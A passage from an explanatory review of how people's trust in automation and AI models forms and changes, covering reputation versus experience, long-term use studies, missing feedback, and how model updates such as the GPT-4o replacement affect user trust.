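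Suppose a player expects the good partner to share 80% of the time, but he actually shares 50%. If she learns at a rate of 0.1, her estimate will average 52% after 24 rounds, and her preference for him will be almost gone. If his reputation lowers her learning rate to 0.02, her estimate will still average 68%. This is the kind of lasting effect that Delgado and colleagues found.

But one firmly held belief can have the same effect. If the player learns by counting trials and gives the partner's reputation as much weight as 40 trials, her estimate after 24 rounds will be 69%. A detailed account of someone's life might well deserve that much weight. To show that the reputation interfered with learning in some further way, researchers would also have to measure how confident players were in their first impression and show that they learned more slowly than that confidence justified.

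*Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* reports a related experiment in which people formed their impressions of partners from experience instead of stories. This time the caudate did respond more strongly to good outcomes than to bad ones. Together, the experiments could mean that hearsay weakens learning from feedback and experience does not, which would be good evidence for two processes. However, the result is an average over four conditions, and the response may have been weaker in some of them. The experiments also differ in other ways, so only a study that gave people both kinds of information could test the difference properly.

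Some findings about the brain fit a single learning process well. According to the review *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity*, the striatum (which includes the caudate) responds more strongly when a partner returns a player's trust than when the partner betrays it. As players learn to expect cooperation, this signal shifts to an earlier moment. A learner with one continually updated expectation would show the same shift, because an outcome is no longer surprising once the learner expects it. The review also describes a region at the front of the brain that is more active while people are building a partnership than after they have learned the partner's reputation. But both stages occur during interaction, so this difference falls within dynamic trust.

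It isn't clear how far these results apply to machines. Hopko and Mehta point out that trust between people depends on integrity and benevolence as well as ability, whereas trust in automation depends mainly on what the system can do. If a good person keeps the money, a player may assume that he had a reason and think no less of his character. An operator can't excuse an inspection drone for missing a pothole in the same way, because the drone has no motives. The results may apply better to humanoid robots and voice assistants, since people tend to treat these more like human partners.

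Experiments with machines give mixed results. The "expert" label seems to have made Madhavan's luggage screeners react more strongly to a machine's errors, not less. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, only the understated reliability figure had a lasting effect, but a general weakening of learning should have made the effect of the overstated figure last too. The closest parallel comes from the maritime task, where students who had read a historical reliability figure appeared not to learn from feedback, but for many of them that figure was mostly right.

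Hopko and Mehta review 11 studies that varied how trustworthy automation seemed and recorded brain activity. In one, de Visser and colleagues combined the labels "expert" and "novice" with reliabilities of 90% and 60%, and found related activity towards the front of the head. A design like this could show whether a good label weakens the brain's response to a machine's errors. The difference between the responses to errors and successes would have to be smaller under the "expert" label than under the "novice" label, because a difference in overall activity between the conditions would not be enough to show this.

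There is also some evidence that people's traits and expectations before they use a machine are related to how their trust later changes. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) compares the Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers found by Yang's research group, using a survey that people completed before the experiment. The types differed in seven of the survey's 28 dimensions, including how well people expected the technology to perform. Chance alone would normally produce one or two differences, so some of the seven are probably real. Disbelievers tended to have low expectations and high neuroticism.

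This may mean that expectations affect how people learn. But disbelievers are defined as people whose trust stays low, so low expectations could put someone in that group just by lowering their initial trust. The evidence would be stronger if two people began with equal trust, and were equally sure of it, but their trust then changed at different rates because of their expectations.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

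To test the two views directly, researchers would need people who hold the same belief equally firmly but acquired it in different ways. One group could watch an aid handle 20 cases and get 17 right, while another reads a report that it got 17 of 20 similar cases right. Everyone would then estimate the aid's reliability and give a range they were fairly sure contained the true figure. If the readers gave wider ranges, perhaps because they doubted the report, the researchers could increase the number of cases in it for later participants until the groups matched.

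Both groups would then work with the aid on the same 80 cases in the same order. The aid might be right 85% of the time for the first 40 cases and 60% for the last 40, so that people had something to learn. After each case, they would see the right answer and the aid's answer, even if they had not used the aid, so that everyone saw the same evidence. They would also rate their trust and estimate the chance that the aid would be right next time, since the two may not change together.

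If people have a single belief about the aid, the groups should on average react to errors the same way and use the aid equally often. If the readers lost trust faster after the first errors, or held on to their estimates longer, the source of a belief would matter as well as its content and firmness. If the groups' estimates stayed the same but one group used the aid more, initial and dynamic trust would relate to behaviour differently.

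The experiment would need about 350 people, 175 in each group, compared with the 28 who met the robot, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A small experiment that found no difference would not be good evidence for a single belief.

Researchers could also retract what they first told people about the aid. Suppose a report leads someone to expect the aid to be right 90% of the time, and she gives that figure the weight of 20 trials. She then sees the aid get 15 of 20 cases right, which lowers her estimate to 82.5%, and learns that the report was about a different model. If she has kept what she read separate from what she saw, she can discard the report and lower her estimate to about 75%. If she has only a running estimate, she can't tell how much of it came from the report. Getting to 75% wouldn't prove that she has two processes, because someone who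 remembers individual cases, as in the model by Lebiere and colleagues, could do the same. But if most people couldn't do it, it would be hard to argue that they keep initial and dynamic trust separate.

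## What happens over months of use and when the system is updated?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who used a system for an hour or two, and most of them found out immediately whether it was right. But the commuter will keep her car for years, and someone who asks a chatbot about a contract may never learn whether the answer was correct. The developer may also change the software while people are still using it.

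### Trust over days, weeks and months

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. After reading the owner's manual, they drove the same route on real roads ten times within two months. Trust rose quickly at first, levelled off after the fifth drive, and did not decline.

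By then the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours. Someone who commutes for 40 minutes each way would have that much experience by the third day. The drivers also took the same route every time, so they probably met few new situations. Their trust may have levelled off because they had learned all they could on that road.

The rise followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice closes the same share of the remaining gap. If that share is half, 20% of the gap remains at the fifth drive and 10% at the tenth. Someone who counts trials follows nearly the same path, because each new drive matters less as the total grows. Under a delta rule with a constant rate, a gap that halved between the first two drives would be almost gone by the tenth. With 15 drivers, though, these curves would be hard to tell apart.

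Some systems give their users little experience to learn from. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed US Air Force pilots in the first year of a field study, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree. They kept a healthy scepticism, attributed faults to hardware problems, and saw the lives it had saved as evidence that it worked.

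A pilot may fly for years without needing such a system, so most of that evidence comes from other people's flights. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 that the system was credited with saving, in Syria. Pilots who heard about this rescue were learning about the system's reputation, which usually shapes trust before use. Initial learned trust can therefore stay important for a whole career if the system rarely acts.

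Studies of AI assistants have mostly been shorter. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains program code. The students answered before and after an 80-minute lecture on the tool, and again after a 10-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a large program. Their average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

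The average stayed flat even though many individual students' trust changed. After the project, 39% of students said their trust had risen since it began, and 37% said it had fallen. Of the 35 whose trust had risen after the lecture, 40% lost trust during the project. Students' agreement that they understood Copilot well enough to predict its behaviour rose much more than trust did, from 2.59 to 3.58 and then 3.83. The students may have been learning when to trust the tool rather than whether to trust it, but they may also have overestimated how well they understood it.

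In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot used personal information about some participants but not others. In all groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session. Everyone used a chatbot and the topic changed daily, so the topics or the repeated questions could explain part of the rise.

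Studies of "repeated" encounters with robots can be even shorter. In *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* (Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad), 45 people played a card game with advice from a small humanoid robot. They played four sessions of under eight minutes each, all on one day. Trust rose slightly and then levelled off. In *The Architecture of Trust* (Alzahrani and Ahmad, 2025), trust also rose over four rounds of a memory game with a robot that was right 80% of the time.

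| Study | System | People | Period | Ratings over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beggiato and colleagues | Adaptive cruise control | 15 | 10 drives in 2 months | Trust rose, then level after the fifth drive |
| Ho and colleagues | Auto-GCAS | F-16 pilots | First year of a field study | Interviews |
| Shah and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 71 | A lecture and a 10-day project | Trust 2.96, 3.08, 3.15 out of 5 |
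| Akbulut and colleagues | Chatbot | 992 | 5 days | Competence up about 0.14 per session |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Humanoid robot | 45 | 4 sessions in one day | Trust 80, 83, 85, 85 out of 100 |

### Does trust at the start predict trust later?

The chatbot study gives a partial answer. Before and after the five days, people rated how acceptable it is to seek advice from chatbots. Those who began one point higher than others ended about 0.6 points higher. Careless answers would lower that figure even if nobody changed their mind, so the initial difference may not have really shrunk by 40%. The question was also about chatbots in general, so the answers are closer to dispositional trust than to trust in the chatbot people used.

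In the robot study, learned trust had correlations of 0.54 and 0.56 with two measures of trust before the game. Some correlation was inevitable, because Alzahrani and colleagues calculated learned trust with a formula that starts from the average of those two measures. Each update moves the value a quarter of the way towards a score for the person's latest experience, so after four updates the starting value still has a weight of 32%.

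Shah and colleagues report how the students' trust changed, but not whether those who trusted Copilot most at the start still trusted it most at the end. How well initial trust in an AI assistant predicts trust or use weeks later is therefore still unknown.

Studies of how trust changes over months of use have to account for people who stop using the system. Suppose half of a tool's new users rate their trust at 70 and half at 40, for an average of 55. If half of the less trusting users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 60, although no one's trust has changed. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings, the share who kept using it depended on which version they had. Researchers therefore need to keep surveying people after they stop using the system.

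### What long use doesn't teach

Trust can level off while users' knowledge of the system gets worse. The drivers in the study by Beggiato and colleagues had read about all of the cruise control's limitations, but they tended to forget the ones they never encountered on the road, and their trust stayed high.

In the AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models*, drivers in the low-knowledge groups did not understand driver-assistance technology better after using it for six months, and some understood it less well. A driver who starts with a wrong idea may need an unusual situation to expose it, and six months of ordinary commuting may not provide one.

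Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodically reminding drivers of the system's limitations. A reminder repeats prior information long after drivers have begun to base their trust on experience with the system. It would have helped the commuter in her first snowfall, nine months after she read the manual.

### When users can't tell whether the answer was right

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why chatbot users often can't judge the answers they get. People mostly ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice may take months to appear. A job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

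When people in their experiments got feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it on the first question and 35% on the fourth. For an AI that was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%. Without feedback, neither share changed systematically.

People could resist some wrong answers even without feedback. On the first question, before anyone had received feedback, the AI persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, but only 57% when it argued for the wrong one. People had felt sure about these questions, so some of them probably knew enough to resist a false argument. But resisting one bad answer did not make them noticeably warier of the next.

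In some earlier experiments, people learned without feedback how good a human adviser was, for example by noticing absurd guesses or giving credit to an adviser who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues deliberately made agreement uninformative. Participants had been wrong on half of the questions they discussed before the final one, and the AI agreed with them on half. Ordinary users may therefore learn somewhat more than these participants did, if they are usually right themselves. If they share a misconception with the chatbot, its agreement will raise their trust in it even though it is wrong.

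Checking answers can also mislead people, even if they ignore the answers they haven't checked. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on subjects a user knows well and 75% of the time on others, and four in five of her questions are about the others. Overall, it is right 79% of the time. She can spot errors only on the subjects she knows, so about 95% of the answers she can check will be right. If she began with the correct figure of 79% and gave it as much weight as 20 checked answers, 200 checked answers would raise her estimate to about 94%. She would then be fairly confident in an estimate that is about 15 points too high.

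Delayed feedback can also be hard to interpret. The gig drivers in *Missing Pieces* could compare the tool's estimate with what they had earned that day. They reported earning about as much as the estimate on 49% of occasions, more on 23% and less on 28%. Their daily trust was higher when the estimate seemed accurate. However, a driver's earnings also depend on traffic, luck and how hard the driver works, so low earnings are weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. The study found no significant evidence that the outcomes of individual interactions had improved drivers' trust when they looked back on their experience as a whole.

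People respond to a lack of feedback in different ways. *The Belief Update Gate* cites work by Lu and Yin in which people with little information about an AI's performance used rules of thumb that led some to rely on it too much and others too little. In the relationship-advice study, people's opinion of the chatbot's competence rose even though they had no correct answers to check its advice against. The advice may have helped them, but familiarity or a pleasant tone could also have raised their opinion, and nothing in the conversations would have corrected a mistaken impression.

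### When an update changes the system

Suppose the maker of the commuter's car sends out the promised fix for the glare fault. The car's name and appearance are the same, but the update has replaced the software that stopped on the hard shoulder. What she learned that Thursday is now evidence about an earlier version. Her dynamic learned trust in the old software becomes part of her initial learned trust in the new one, much as experience with her previous car did when she bought this one.

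How much the old record should count depends on how much versions differ. Suppose a user has checked 400 answers from an AI assistant and found 80% of them right. If the reliability of successive versions typically differs by about 10 percentage points, those 400 answers are only about as useful for judging the new version as 15 of its own answers would be. Suppose the new version is right 95% of the time. If she gives the old record the weight of 15 answers, her estimate of the new version's reliability will average 87.5% after 15 new ones. If she doesn't know about the update and counts every answer equally, it will average 80.5%, and reaching 87.5% will take 400 new answers. When an update makes the system worse, counting every answer equally will lead her to trust it too much. People who give recent answers more weight would adjust sooner, whether the system gets better or worse.

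After an update, the user has to relearn what errors the system makes as well as how reliable it is overall. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI perform worse together, because it conflicts with what the person has learned about the AI's errors.

Suppose an inspector has 100 road images, 80 clear and 20 foggy. The old aid is right on all the clear images and none of the foggy ones. Knowing this, she accepts its answers on clear images and inspects the foggy ones herself, getting 75% of them right. Together they get 95 images right. The new aid is right on 72 clear images and 18 foggy ones, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. If she keeps her old habit, they now get 87 right. Even if she learns the new pattern and accepts every answer, they get 90. They did better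 with the old aid, although it was less accurate, because she could predict its errors.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains. They propose penalizing the new version during training for errors the old one didn't make, which may sacrifice some accuracy.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its outputs. Some found the new model less reliable for complex professional tasks. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests instead that the protest was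 a form of grief over a lost companion rather than a rational judgement of the model's abilities.

Each explanation probably applies to some users. The inspector's example shows that people can have a good reason to complain even if the new model does better on tests. But people who post under a protest hashtag are not a representative sample, and someone who misses the old model's warmth may also describe it as more reliable.

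The change also affected trust in the company. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from the protest by theme and found that 8,787, about 15% of those it could classify, concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Users who feel that a company removed a model without fair warning may trust its next model less at first, whatever that model can do. They may also put less effort into learning how it works, since the company could replace it too.

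Reactions on Reddit varied a lot between releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyses 668,000 posts from October 2022 to December 2025, and describes a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around its successor, GPT-5.1. Over that period, the share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% to 46%, although the models became far more capable. For Anthropic's models, it fell from 49% to 27%. Expectations may have risen faster than OpenAI's models improved, but the people posting had also changed by the end. Sentiment is a poor measure of trust, since people also complain about prices and usage limits.

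### Experiments on updates and changes in accuracy

The most direct experiment, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), tested whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. Its 280 participants watched a software agent play a simple game on a grid and corrected its moves. The system then offered them whichever of several ready-made agents agreed best with their corrections. The researchers had warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. Over five rounds, most participants watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep.

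When the update was harmful overall, people who saw both agents on the board they had just corrected chose the better agent 42% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw a board on which the agents' scores differed most. The corrected board was misleading because the system had picked the new agent for its agreement with their corrections on that board. Someone who tests a new chatbot only on the question the old one got wrong makes a similar mistake.

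The second group had an easier task, since a large difference in scores makes the answer nearly obvious. A developer can find such a case in a game with a score, but would find it much harder to do so for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions. The experiment also measured trust only after the fifth round, so it doesn't show how trust changed after each update.

Simply announcing an update may affect trust. Solomon and colleagues cite research by Pareek and others in which telling people that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after the model had failed. This is useful if the update fixed the problem, but otherwise the announcement gives people a reason to discount failures that still matter.

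Two older experiments changed a system's accuracy during use. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), one participant noticed that the system had become much better but had already lost trust in it because of its earlier mistakes. Five said that their trust had fallen over time, although the system had become more accurate. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that changing the accuracy had no significant effect on trust. People who gave the system feedback trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not its accuracy changed. This may be because correcting a system draws attention to its errors.

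None of this work measured the same people's trust in a familiar AI assistant before and after a real version change. A good experiment would change the model for half of the users and tell half of each group that the model had changed. Comparing the four groups would show how much people react to the announcement and how much to the new model's performance.

Until someone tests this, a simple calculation gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose a user finds out twice a week whether an assistant's answer was right, and the developer replaces the model every two months. She will see about 17 outcomes from each version. If what she knew before using a version should count as much as 15 outcomes, it will still make up nearly half of her estimate when the next version arrives, and about two-thirds on average over the two months. She could use the assistant every day for years and still base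 most of her trust in the current version on what she knew before using it.
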